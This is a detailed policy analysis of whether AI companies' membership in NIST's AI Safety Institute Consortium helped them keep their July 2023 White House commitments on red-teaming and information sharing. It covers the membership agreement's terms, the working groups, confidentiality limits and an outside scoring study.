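# The White House AI Commitment Signatories in NIST's AI Safety Institute Consortium

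## What did the seven companies promise, and what did they join?

The US AI Safety Institute Consortium is a research partnership between the US government and outside organisations. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical standards, launched it in February 2024 with more than 200 members. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. Its first members included the seven AI developers that had made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

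The two relevant commitments were to test their models for dangerous behaviour and to work toward sharing information about risks, which included joining or setting up a forum. Whether the consortium helped the companies keep either promise depends a good deal on how the White House worded the promises and what sort of body NIST then built.

### The two promises

President Joe Biden convened the seven companies on 21 July 2023. The White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), groups their eight promises under safety, security and trust. The two safety promises cover testing and information sharing. The other six are to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), reward outsiders who find flaws, mark AI-generated content, report publicly, research societal risks, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate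 change.

The commitments had no legal force. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), states only that the companies intend to keep them until regulation on substantially the same issues takes effect. It describes them as a first step toward binding obligations. The White House also assigned nobody to check compliance. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) count this as a key design flaw in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

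The first commitment is to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose: testers try to make a model behave harmfully or fail, so that its developer learns of the weakness before someone exploits it. Under the White House text each company was to develop a detailed red-teaming regime for all major public releases of new models within scope, and to draw on independent experts as well as its own staff. Five areas were to get significant attention:

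- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as help with designing or acquiring a weapon
- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities
- the effects of connecting a model to tools and other systems, up to the control of physical equipment
- the capacity of a model to copy itself
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination

The companies also agreed to publicly disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures and to support research into how AI systems reach decisions and how to make those systems harder to misuse.

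The words "within scope" narrow the promise. Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and they list GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Read literally, a company could release a model about as good as GPT-4 without having promised to red-team it. It is also unclear whether "current" refers to July 2023 or to the day of each release. The White House fact sheet leaves out this limit and announces that the companies would test their AI systems, internally and externally, before release, which is a larger promise than the one they made.

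The second commitment begins more loosely. The companies undertake to "work toward" sharing information with one another and with governments about trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities (abilities that appear in a model without anyone having aimed for them), and attempts to get around safeguards. More concretely, they promise to set up or join a "forum or mechanism" where they can work out common safety standards and best practices for frontier AI and put them into use. As an example of such standards, the White House cited the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that NIST had published in January 2023 to help organisations manage the risks of their AI systems. NIST's consortium was created months after the companies made these commitments.

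A company can satisfy the forum clause by joining a forum, whatever happens in the meetings afterwards. Even exchanging information inside the forum is optional under the wording, since the forum "can facilitate" sharing about new capabilities and emerging threats. But a company that joined and never told anyone about a dangerous capability would have done little toward the commitment's wider aim.

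A company can't meet its red-teaming commitment just by joining a membership organisation, because someone has to try to break the particular model in each major release. The organisation might improve the methods and even supply some of the outside experts.

Wang and colleagues built a scoring scheme from the text. They split the red-teaming commitment into three yes-or-no checks: internal red-teaming, external red-teaming, and coverage of the risks in the text. They split the second commitment into four: sharing with companies, sharing with government, having a forum or mechanism, and whether that forum shares information on risks. Of these seven checks, joining a suitable body satisfies only the one for having a forum or mechanism. It could help satisfy others in the second group, but only if information is then shared.

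Four of the seven companies had a good claim to have met the forum clause, by founding a body, more than six months before the consortium's launch. On 26 July 2023, five days after the White House meeting, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that works on the safety of the most advanced models. Their joint announcement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), listed "information sharing among companies and governments" as one of the group's three priorities for its first year, which is very close to the language of the second commitment.

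Amazon, Meta and Inflection did not belong to the Frontier Model Forum when they joined the consortium. The Forum announced on 20 May 2024 that Amazon and Meta were joining, and its *Membership* page lists all of the seven companies except Inflection, which belonged only to the consortium. If consortium membership helped any company meet the forum clause in a way that nothing else already had, it more likely helped these three than the Forum's founders.

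### How the consortium came about

The consortium grew out of Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 4.1 gave the Department of Commerce, acting through NIST, 270 days to complete several tasks. NIST had to write guidelines for developing AI safely, including a generative AI companion to its Risk Management Framework, and guidelines to enable developers to red-team their models. It also had to start an initiative on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and help make testing environments available.

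Section 4.1 gave NIST, a modest standards agency, more work than it could easily do alone, but did not mention a consortium. NIST (2023) acknowledged that it would "rely heavily on engagement with industry and relevant stakeholders".

The order also provided for compulsory reporting of some of the same information. Section 4.2 told the Secretary of Commerce to require companies developing the most powerful and potentially dangerous models to report their red-team results to the federal government. This requirement was based on the Defense Production Act and applied whether or not a company had made the voluntary commitments or joined the consortium. President Donald Trump had revoked the order by the end of January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The voluntary commitments stayed in place, Wang and colleagues note, and so did the consortium.

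Two announcements followed the order within days. On 1 November 2023, during a summit on AI safety in the United Kingdom, the Department of Commerce (2023) said it would establish the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) inside NIST to lead the government's work on AI safety, particularly evaluating the most advanced models. In June 2025 the department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Gina Raimondo, who was Secretary of Commerce when the institute was founded, had also helped secure the companies' commitments in July 2023.

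NIST published its call for members, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), the next day. It invited any organisation that could contribute expertise, products, data or models to send a letter of interest. Those it selected would sign a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement, the contract that sets the terms of membership. NIST would choose among complete letters on a first come, first served basis.

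NIST planned nine tasks for the group. The first was to develop guidelines, tools and best practices that would help industry standards evolve. Others dealt with benchmarks for potentially harmful capabilities, test environments, the authentication of digital content and workforce skills. NIST also wanted "a convening space" where members could hold an informed dialogue and share information and knowledge. In the second White House commitment, the companies had promised to join a forum for shared standards and best practices, and NIST was now opening one.

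The consortium's work matches the first commitment much less closely. One of its nine tasks was to develop "guidance, methods, skills and practices for successful red-teaming", which concerns how to test. The notice also provided for assessing "test systems and prototypes", but the purpose was to inform NIST's future measurement work. It did not put the consortium in charge of red-teaming each company's new models before release.

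Even on information sharing, the consortium did not fully match what the companies had promised. NIST said the consortium's work would be "open and transparent", which is sensible for writing standards but less suited to one developer warning another about a new way to defeat its safeguards, or telling the government that an unreleased model has an alarming capability.

NIST first asked for letters by 2 December 2023 and had received more than 600 by 15 January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). On 7 February the department named Elizabeth Kelly as US AISI's first director and Elham Tabassi as its first chief technology officer. Raimondo launched the consortium the next day.

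According to the Department of Commerce's launch release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety*, the consortium would contribute to the "priority actions" in the executive order, including guidelines for red-teaming, capability evaluations, risk management and the watermarking of synthetic content. It would also lay the foundations for "a new measurement science in AI safety", meaning agreed and repeatable ways to find out what an AI system can do and how it fails. FedScoop's *Commerce launches AI safety consortium with more than 200 stakeholders* quotes Secretary Raimondo as saying at the press conference that the institute's work could not be "done in a bubble separate from industry".

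In the Department of Commerce's release, Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, called the consortium "a critical forum" and credited the executive order. The release never mentions the companies' July 2023 commitments, although those included a clause about a forum.

### Who else was on the list

All seven companies appear on NIST's published list of the consortium's inaugural members, with Amazon listed as "Amazon.com" and Inflection as "Inflection AI". The White House announced eight more signatories to the commitments on 12 September 2023 and added Apple on 26 July 2024. All nine were also inaugural members.

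| Signed the commitments | Companies | On the February 2024 member list |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | All seven |
| September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | All eight, Stability AI as a provisional member |
| July 2024 | Apple | Yes, more than five months before it signed |

The September companies signed a slightly different text. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) defines which models are in scope by comparison with the signatory's own best model so far, instead of the industry frontier. This rule is stricter for a company some way behind the leaders, since its next improved model would count even if GPT-4 remained ahead. Other changes loosened the text. Companies had to attend to the listed red-teaming risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities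 and use case", and the information-sharing commitment gained a proviso about privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations. The promise to establish or join a forum did not change.

Apple was a member of the consortium in February 2024 but had not made any of the White House commitments, so membership cannot have depended on them.

Most of the other members had no connection with the commitments. NIST's list includes Bank of America, Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo, as well as Carnegie Mellon, Cornell and Princeton. Civil society groups include the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the National Fair Housing Alliance. Specialist testers of AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, are also members, as are Deere & Company, Pfizer and the New York Public Library. The Frontier Model Forum joined too, so its four founders were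 represented through it as well as through their own memberships.

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale and that it has processes for assessing their safety, and it must help fund the Forum for at least three years. NIST, by contrast, wanted a broad mix of organisations with something to contribute for its consortium. Consortium membership therefore did not distinguish the seven companies from the later signatories, or from organisations that had never built an AI model and had promised the White House nothing.

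## What did membership require, and what did it leave out?

Members signed a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA) that followed a template NIST issued in December 2023. Federal laboratories use CRADAs to do joint research with companies, universities and other outsiders. Under 15 U.S.C. § 3710a, the laboratory can contribute staff, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, but it can't pay its partners. The partners can contribute all of these as well as money. A CRADA is legally distinct from a procurement contract, so companies that signed one were not selling goods or services to NIST.

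Members joined by signing a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), and in a NIST consortium "everyone signs the same one", according to the slides for prospective members in NIST's *A USAISI Workshop*. NIST made an exception only for bodies legally barred from entering CRADAs, which could join under a separate agreement. OpenAI therefore took on the same general obligations as a bank or a university. Uniform terms work well for writing shared guidelines but much less well for testing one company's unreleased model, which needs particular terms on access, security and who sees the results.

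### What members had to do

The template set a fee of $1,000 a year, which VentureBeat also reported at the launch. That was trivial for a company like Microsoft. If all of the 200 or so first members paid it, NIST collected around $200,000 a year, which can't have paid for much research. For comparison, VentureBeat reported that a bipartisan group of senators had just asked for $10 million to help set up US AISI.

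Members also had to contribute their staff's knowledge. NIST had listed the fields it wanted, including red-teaming, AI governance, psychometrics and economic analysis. It expected each member to take part in at least one working group.

These duties were fairly soft. The agreement required "reasonable efforts", so a member had to make a sensible attempt but would not break the agreement just because its work produced little. Either side could also leave on 30 days' notice.

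NIST's public notice said it would expect members to contribute expertise, "models, data and/or products", infrastructure, and space for researchers and meetings. The template treated models and data as possible contributions, so it did not require Google or Anthropic to hand over a model. A general duty to supply them would have made little sense with this membership. The first member list from NIST (2024) includes two organizations without a frontier model: the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, which belongs to the American trade union federation, and the Bank Policy Institute.

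A developer could still volunteer a model. NIST asked each applicant to say in its letter of interest which products, services, data or other technical capabilities it would use in the consortium's activities, but did not promise to use what applicants proposed. A developer that did volunteer a model would only have had to make reasonable efforts. So a company could be a member in good standing by paying the fee and sending knowledgeable people to a working group, without giving anyone else access to its models.

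VentureBeat quoted NIST's claim at the launch that the consortium was "the largest collection of test and evaluation teams established to date". The consortium may well have included these teams, but their employers had not agreed to let them test one another's systems.

### The five working groups

NIST first proposed four groups: generative AI, synthetic content, evaluating AI capabilities, and society and technology. It put red-teaming under the evaluation group, along with "pre-deployment testing and post-deployment monitoring". By the time it wrote the agreement, NIST had settled on five. It gave red-teaming its own group and dropped society and technology, which would have worked on standards and on putting the AI Risk Management Framework into practice.

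The research plan took the groups' tasks largely from Executive Order 14110:

- **Risk Management for Generative AI** was to work on the companion to the AI Risk Management Framework, covering risks particular to systems that generate text, images and other content.
- **Synthetic Content** dealt with ways to authenticate digital content, label what AI has generated (for instance with a watermark) and detect it when nobody has labelled it.
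- **Capability Evaluations** was to develop guidance and benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm, and help make test environments available.
- **Red-Teaming** was to develop guidelines that developers could follow when attacking their own models.
- **Safety and Security** was to develop guidance on managing the risks of dual-use foundation models, the executive order's term for powerful general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public safety.

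The same five groups appear in slides that NIST (2024) prepared in June 2024, when the consortium had more than 280 members. According to the slides, the groups' role is to "sustain, scale, and implement" parts of the executive order.

Three of the groups bear directly on the companies' promise to red-team their models: Capability Evaluations, Red-Teaming, and Safety and Security. But a company did not have to join any of them, and the agreement did not require it to use their benchmarks and procedures on its own models. A company could have met the expectation on participation by sending its watermarking specialists to only the Synthetic Content group, while doing nothing about red-teaming.

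NIST had run similar consortia before. Its workshop slides compare the new one to groups such as the Genome in a Bottle Consortium, which characterises reference human genomes so that laboratories can check their own sequencing against them. NIST calls these groups' problems "pre-competitive", meaning that rivals can work on them together because the answers help everyone without revealing anyone's product. That description covers a method for measuring whether a model can help with a cyberattack, but not the finding that a particular company's unreleased model can.

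### What members could share, and with whom

Two articles of the agreement limited what information could be shared. Under article 4.2, NIST would not pass a member's proprietary information to non-federal members. If Amazon gave NIST confidential details of a model, NIST could not relay them to Meta, or to a university in the same working group. Under article 4.5, members could not disclose the results of their joint work to outsiders until NIST had published the collective results.

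The first of these limits is in tension with the companies' commitment to share information. When Wang and colleagues score whether a company shares information with other companies, they count only information it has not disclosed publicly. Much of that information is probably proprietary, and NIST had agreed not to pass proprietary information from one company to another. Article 4.2 restricted NIST, but companies could still choose to share their own proprietary information with each other directly.

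There is also some tension with NIST's public description of the work as "open and transparent". NIST repeated the phrase in its answers to applicants' questions and then referred them to the CRADA for the details on intellectual property. The workshop slides were more careful and promised an open and transparent approach "where possible". The two positions are compatible if openness refers to the finished guidelines, since article 4.5 assumed that NIST would publish. They are hard to reconcile if it means that outsiders could follow the work as it went along. (NIST has since dropped the phrase from its page for new applicants.)

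There is a good case for confidentiality, starting with the law. U.S. Code section 3710a(c)(7)(A) forbids disclosing trade secrets and confidential commercial information that a partner provides under a CRADA, so NIST could not have offered members a fully open consortium. The next paragraph lets a laboratory director protect commercially sensitive research results, normally for up to five years. Applicants did not have these protections before they signed. NIST told them to leave proprietary information out of their letters of interest because it would not treat anything in the letters as proprietary.

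Companies might also have stopped sharing information. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), which considers what national AI safety institutes should tell each other, warns that an institute could lose AI companies' trust by passing on too much proprietary information, and that companies not legally required to share may then withhold what the institute needs. It adds that leaks become more likely as more parties receive the information. Both concerns apply fairly strongly to a voluntary body with hundreds of members, several of them direct competitors.

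Some findings are also dangerous in themselves. According to the same paper, many tests for hazardous capabilities depend on special techniques for drawing those capabilities out of a model, and those techniques could help someone misuse it. Researchers who run or publish studies of how much AI helps with developing biological or chemical weapons may also inadvertently violate national security laws or the treaties banning those weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

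There is still reason to tell rival developers about a serious hazard, since their own next models may well have it. One obstacle is competition law, under which exchanges of information between rivals can be suspect. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes an antitrust exemption for AI safety, modelled on one that Congress created in 2015 for companies sharing information about cybersecurity threats. It argues that many risks from frontier models call for real-time warnings, just as cyber threats do. Under Article 4.5, by contrast, outsiders waited for NIST to publish.

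### The national security exclusion

Under Article 4.6, the consortium's purpose did not include test results on specific models that may raise national security concerns. The article referred to separate agreements for handling those results.

The exclusion covered much of what the companies had promised to look for. Of the five areas in the White House's red-teaming commitment, weapons risks and cyber capabilities are plainly national security matters, and a model's capacity to copy itself or control physical equipment could easily become one. Bias and discrimination would usually remain within the consortium's purpose. The word "may" also broadens the exclusion, because article 4.6 could apply to a result that a company had not confirmed was dangerous.

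The article did not rule out the subject of weapons altogether. At the consortium's first in-person meeting in December 2024, members presented work on evaluating the risk that people might misuse foundation models to cause chemical or biological harm. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* says this work covered capability assessment, threat modelling (working out who might do what harm, and how) and evaluation methodology. Members could therefore discuss how to build a good test for biological risk, but a particular model's alarming score on that test had to be discussed elsewhere.

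That division is defensible, because evaluating a dangerous model properly can require handling that a consortium of banks, charities and universities could not provide. Under the bilateral testing agreements described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, for example, developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and evaluators can work in classified settings. But membership alone gave the government no established channel for receiving the results it most needed.

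### A worked case: dangerous help with biology

Suppose that in autumn 2024 one of the seven companies is about to release a new model. Its red team switches off the safeguards and finds that the model can help someone with little training get past the mistakes that would normally stop them from growing a dangerous pathogen. The company treats the finding as confidential.

Consortium membership would not oblige a signatory to disclose a finding from its own laboratory unless it had chosen to offer that finding as part of its contribution. A signatory that had paid its fee and sent staff to a working group could withhold the finding and remain a member in good standing, though its silence would be hard to reconcile with what it promised the White House.

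If the company wants to tell the government, article 4.6 applies, because this is a test result on a specific model with obvious national security implications. The proper way to share it is under a separate agreement with US AISI, though a company without one could still approach officials informally. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes a developer briefing an agency on a new capability or preliminary red-teaming findings as a voluntary exchange, with the content agreed by both sides. In 2024, the executive order might also have required the company to report the result.

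An employee might still mention the finding to NIST staff during consortium work. Article 4.2 would then stop NIST from passing the confidential details to the other six companies, even if one of them were days away from releasing a model with the same problem.

The company could warn the other six itself, since the information is its own. It would first want a lawyer's view on antitrust and a secure way to describe the capability without giving instructions others could follow. The Frontier Model Forum has built a channel for such warnings. According to its *Progress Update*, the information members may share includes capabilities related to developing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and they have successfully shared information under the arrangement. Inflection, which is not a Forum member, would need to be told another way.

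The company could also share part of what it learned with the consortium. For example, its usual multiple-choice biology test might have missed the problem, which appeared only when testers asked the model to help fix a failed experiment. The Capability Evaluations group existed to collect such lessons about method. The company could propose a harmless version of the better test without naming its model or giving its score. Researchers already use such stand-ins, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "benign proxy tasks". For instance, they measure how much a model helps someone culture low-risk bacteria.

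If the group then tried out the new test together, the results would be the consortium's, and under article 4.5 the company could not describe them to outsiders until NIST published. But the company made its original finding alone, on its own model, so article 4.5 would probably not prevent it from telling the public that the model had failed a biological safety test and that it was delaying the release.

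## How far was membership counted as progress?

Membership counted for little as progress on the commitments. Amazon cited the consortium when it described its progress, but it listed only what the consortium was doing, not what Amazon had done there. Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments does not mention the consortium. In the most detailed outside assessment, Wang and colleagues gave every signatory one point out of a possible 30 for being a member. That point was for having a forum, and membership earned no signatory a point for testing models or sharing information.

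### What the companies said about it

On the day the consortium launched, Amazon announced that it had joined and offered US AISI $5 million in computing credits, 5,000 times the annual membership fee. The credits were for developing ways to evaluate the safety of foundation models, and Amazon was especially interested in very large models and better testing before release. This purpose is close to the subject of the red-teaming commitment. The announcement also mentioned the White House commitments, but Amazon did not claim that joining the consortium fulfilled any of them. Because the announcement only welcomed a new body and promised help, it is not evidence of what happened afterwards.

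Amazon came closer to claiming compliance in a mid-2024 statement marking the first anniversary of the commitments. It claimed "significant progress" in several areas, including "public-private information sharing". Its only example of collaboration and information sharing was the consortium, which it credited with advancing safety research, evaluating models and developing guidelines. A reader would reasonably conclude that membership had helped Amazon keep its second commitment. But Amazon did not name a working group it had joined, a test it had contributed, or anything it had told another company or the government.

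The anniversary statement also described the consortium as "conducting safety evaluations of models and systems". This seems to conflict with Amazon's launch-day announcement, which said "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium". The statements could both be true if members were evaluating only prototypes or research models, but someone who read only the anniversary statement could easily think the consortium was testing the models Amazon sells.

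Amazon's Vasi Philomin published a longer progress update later in 2024. Wang and colleagues cite it as evidence that Amazon joined the consortium, and they count that membership toward the forum clause of the second commitment. They found no evidence in the update that Amazon shared non-public information with the government.

Anthropic keeps a page on how it is meeting its voluntary commitments, which Wang and colleagues recommend as a model for other companies. In a version marked November 2024, Anthropic (2024) lists the White House commitments among eight sets of promises but does not mention the consortium. Under information sharing, it cites its role in founding the Frontier Model Forum and its work with the UK and US AI safety institutes on independent testing. When Anthropic updated the page in July 2026, it still did not mention the consortium, though it cited quite minor dealings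 with NIST, such as its response to a request for information on the security of AI agents.

Anthropic was a consortium member but didn't mention it, perhaps because it had better evidence of progress. It co-founded the Frontier Model Forum and lets the government test its models, so it has little to gain from adding that it also belongs to a group of more than 200 organisations.

(The Anthropic page is also less helpful on the White House commitments than its format suggests. Most sections end with a list of the commitments they relate to, and in the 2024 version none of those lists includes the July 2023 promises. They appear only in the index at the end.)

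The accounts by Meta, Microsoft and Inflection that Wang and colleagues identify all date from 2023, before the consortium launched, so these companies could not yet have claimed any progress through it. Meta instead said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material on its models' capabilities and limitations. The researchers rejected this because they counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Inflection wrote about its internal safety team and the outside experts it had hired to attack its models.

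Microsoft has since published a *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), which the researchers consulted for information on red-teaming. In it, Microsoft reported that it was building up its capacity for external red-teaming but did not make clear whether outside experts had yet tested its models.

Wang and colleagues found that Google's undated account of the commitments refers to conferences and other meetings, but not to a sustained arrangement for giving the government non-public information. They cite OpenAI's 2024 safety update for the company's policy on managing severe risks and its work on child safety. They used NIST's list to establish that both companies were consortium members. Because that list is the obvious place to check membership, their use of it does not show that Google and OpenAI never claimed credit for joining.

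In July 2024 Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked all seven companies about each of their commitments, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, Heikkilä found evidence of technical steps such as red-teaming and watermarking, and of investment in safety research. There was less evidence of progress on information sharing, even though the six companies that replied had belonged to the consortium for five months. At about the same time, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* called adherence to the commitments as a whole "patchy".

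There were no official checks on the companies' progress, so outsiders had to keep writing to press offices. In December 2024, the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, was still asking Amazon for a statement on its progress.

### One point out of thirty

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point only if the team found documents, public by the end of 2024, showing that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

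Every company earned the point for having a forum or mechanism, and the researchers attribute this to consortium membership. The point therefore doesn't distinguish companies that took the commitments seriously from those that did not. OpenAI, which had the highest overall score at 83%, and Apple, which had the lowest at 13%, both earned it.

Consortium membership did not earn any company the further point for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. The researchers gave that point to seven of the 16 signatories, six of them for belonging to the Frontier Model Forum. To qualify, a forum had to restrict who could join and what members did with the information, and the information had to be sensitive and not already public. NIST restricted what members could do with joint results, so the consortium arguably met part of this test, but the researchers had no evidence that members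 were sharing sensitive information.

They are not entirely consistent about whether the consortium shares such information. In the main text they write that it is "not clear that this occurs in the Consortium", but in several of their company tables they state, based on public evidence, that it does not. The more cautious wording is better, since public evidence can't rule out private exchanges.

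Membership did not count as sharing information with government either, although NIST is a government agency and the companies' staff were meeting its officials. Wang and colleagues required companies to share non-public information related to safety through a sustained arrangement, and found no evidence that they did this through the consortium. Only Anthropic and OpenAI earned the point, because of their separate agreements with US AISI on access to their models.

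The seven companies' results on the two commitments were as follows:

| Company | Has a forum | Shares with companies | Forum shares risk information | Shares with government | Information-sharing score | Red-teaming score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
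| Inflection | Yes | No | No | No | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 |

Inflection best shows how much membership counted on its own, because it was the only one of the seven companies outside the Frontier Model Forum. It received one point for information sharing, which came from its membership in the consortium. The researchers also looked at its involvement in the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, but saw no sign that companies shared private information with each other there. They also gave Inflection no credit for answering the UK government's questions before the 2023 summit, because they had no evidence that its answers contained non-public information.

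Without its consortium membership, Inflection would probably have scored zero on information sharing and 10 points overall instead of 11. I would not put much weight on the exact figure.

The Partnership on AI might have satisfied the forum test instead, but the researchers did not need to decide whether it did. Five later signatories (Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Nvidia and Palantir) also earned their only information-sharing point through membership in the consortium.

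The other six companies would have lost no points, because all of them belonged to the Frontier Model Forum by the end of 2024, which meets the same test. Forum membership also earned each of them two points that consortium membership did not, one for sharing with other companies and one for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks.

Wang and colleagues treated the Forum more generously than the consortium. They documented no particular exchange of information in either body, but they accepted the Forum's role in facilitating information sharing as sufficient evidence. This is reasonable, because a few frontier developers with an explicit plan to share information are more likely to exchange warnings than a large group that includes banks and universities. Still, Amazon's three points out of four do not establish that it ever told a competitor about a dangerous capability.

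No company earned a red-teaming point through the consortium. OpenAI earned all three points for its internal testing of its o1 model, its network of outside experts, and external tests of o1 that covered every risk area in the commitment. Anthropic also earned all three, through its own testing and its work with outside specialists. Google and Meta did not earn the point for coverage. The researchers found no testing by either company of how its model interacts with other systems and tools, and none by Meta of self-replication. Amazon and Microsoft earned only the point for internal red-teaming. Inflection earned none because it had published too little detail about its tests.

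A company could get more credit for taking part in a single event than for belonging to the consortium. Anthropic, Google and Meta received credit for external red-teaming partly because they had joined the 2023 Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, where outsiders attacked their models.

The study's main limit is that it can't detect private sharing. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. If Google had used a working group to warn NIST staff about a new way around its model's safeguards, and neither side had announced it, Google would still have scored zero for sharing with government. This is a bigger problem for information sharing than for most of the other commitments, because a good channel for sensitive warnings should leave few public traces.

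Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a company may not have the right to reveal what it has shared with a government or another company. They still think companies could publish more without harming their finances, reputation or security. For instance, a company could confirm that it has a channel for reporting dangerous capabilities without describing any capabilities it has reported.

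### What members were allowed to say

Members were not completely free to describe the consortium as they wished. Article 7.5 of the 2023 membership agreement gave them a pre-approved text, which Amazon used in its launch-day announcement. It states that the company is collaborating with NIST "to establish a new measurement science" that will promote trustworthy AI and its responsible use. It adds that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse any product or service.

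A company could not show much progress with this text, because it describes the consortium's purpose but leaves no room for the member's contributions. The disclaimer also undercuts any suggestion that NIST had checked a member's models, which a company citing membership under the red-teaming commitment would most want to imply.

NIST tightened the rule in 2026, when it renamed the consortium and sent existing members an amendment to their agreements. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, published that July, the amended agreement limits members to one approved statement about the consortium. The new statement keeps the disclaimer but replaces "trustworthy AI" with "innovative and secure development and use of AI." NIST writes that "any further public statements should not be made" and says it will take "appropriate action" against members who go beyond the approved language.

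The rule is strict enough to cover ordinary corporate publicity. NIST was answering a question about whether members could describe themselves on LinkedIn as "Member NIST AI Consortium" or say they were excited to have joined. Members may repost NIST's own announcements, and they can send NIST a draft of an op-ed or other external piece for review and clearance. Amazon's February 2024 announcement, which expressed excitement and included a $5 million offer, would have needed that clearance under the new rule.

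The 2026 rule came too late to explain most of the companies' silence, because Heikkilä's survey and the evidence in Wang and colleagues stop in 2024, when the earlier agreement applied. Article 7.5 might explain why a cautious company would say only that it was a member, and the confidentiality of joint results gave it another reason to leave out details. Neither explains why Anthropic did not mention the consortium at all, since it could have pasted the approved text into its page. Amazon twice went well beyond that text.

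It seems more likely that the companies had little to report from the consortium, or had stronger evidence from elsewhere. Six could cite the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic and OpenAI could also cite direct testing by the government. Inflection had the most to gain from citing its membership, but it did not reply to *MIT Technology Review*.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies regularly publish verifiable accounts of how they have met each commitment. A company that has signed the 2026 amendment can't describe its consortium work in such an account unless NIST approves the text first. Anyone repeating the study would therefore have to rely largely on NIST to find out what the companies had done in the consortium.

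## What did the consortium produce?

NIST has published very little that it attributes to the consortium. The clearest example is an August 2025 post about AI agents. In its main AI guidelines, NIST credits its own staff, another working group and public comments. The government tested companies' models under agreements separate from the consortium. The consortium may well have done useful work in private.

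### The first meeting in person

Members first met in person at the University of Maryland in December 2024, ten months after the launch. The consortium had more than 290 members by then. NIST reported that members presented three pieces of work at this plenary, and it described each in about a sentence.

One was a voluntary template for reporting data and analysis on how an organisation manages the risks of generative AI. It went with AI 600-1, the guide to those risks that NIST had published in July. A common template would have suited the companies' promise to share information about risks, because readers could have compared the companies' answers. NIST does not appear to have published the template, so it is unclear whether any of the seven companies used it.

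Members also presented findings on how to evaluate whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. These do not seem to be public either. The remaining presentation assessed safeguards against deliberate misuse, including for models that a company hosts and users can access only by sending requests. NIST summarised that assessment in its announcement but did not reproduce it.

There can be good reasons to withhold findings on chemical and biological misuse, since a detailed account of a test may help someone who intends harm, but it is harder to see a reason to withhold a reporting form.

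The August 2025 post, "Lessons learned from the consortium: Tool use in agent systems", deals with one of the five areas in the red-teaming commitment, the effects of connecting a model to tools. An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, often by operating other software, such as a web browser or an email account. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which cites the post, lists CAISI and the consortium as joint authors.

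In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) mentions a workshop to develop taxonomies of agents' tool use, which is probably the same work. A taxonomy gives testers a shared vocabulary, so two teams can tell whether they are examining the same behaviour. This is useful groundwork, but it is not a test of any company's agent.

### Whom NIST credits for its guidelines

NIST issued four main documents on AI between 2024 and 2026 that overlap with the working groups' tasks. NIST would probably have acknowledged any large contribution the consortium made to them.

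The Risk Management for Generative AI group was supposed to work on NIST's AI 600-1 (2024), whose title begins *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. It covers twelve risks, from help with building weapons to confidently stated falsehoods, and suggests ways to manage them. In the acknowledgments, NIST thanks eight named staff members and guest researchers, "the community", and in particular the NIST Generative AI Public Working Group. The document mentions the consortium only in a general paragraph about NIST's AI work.

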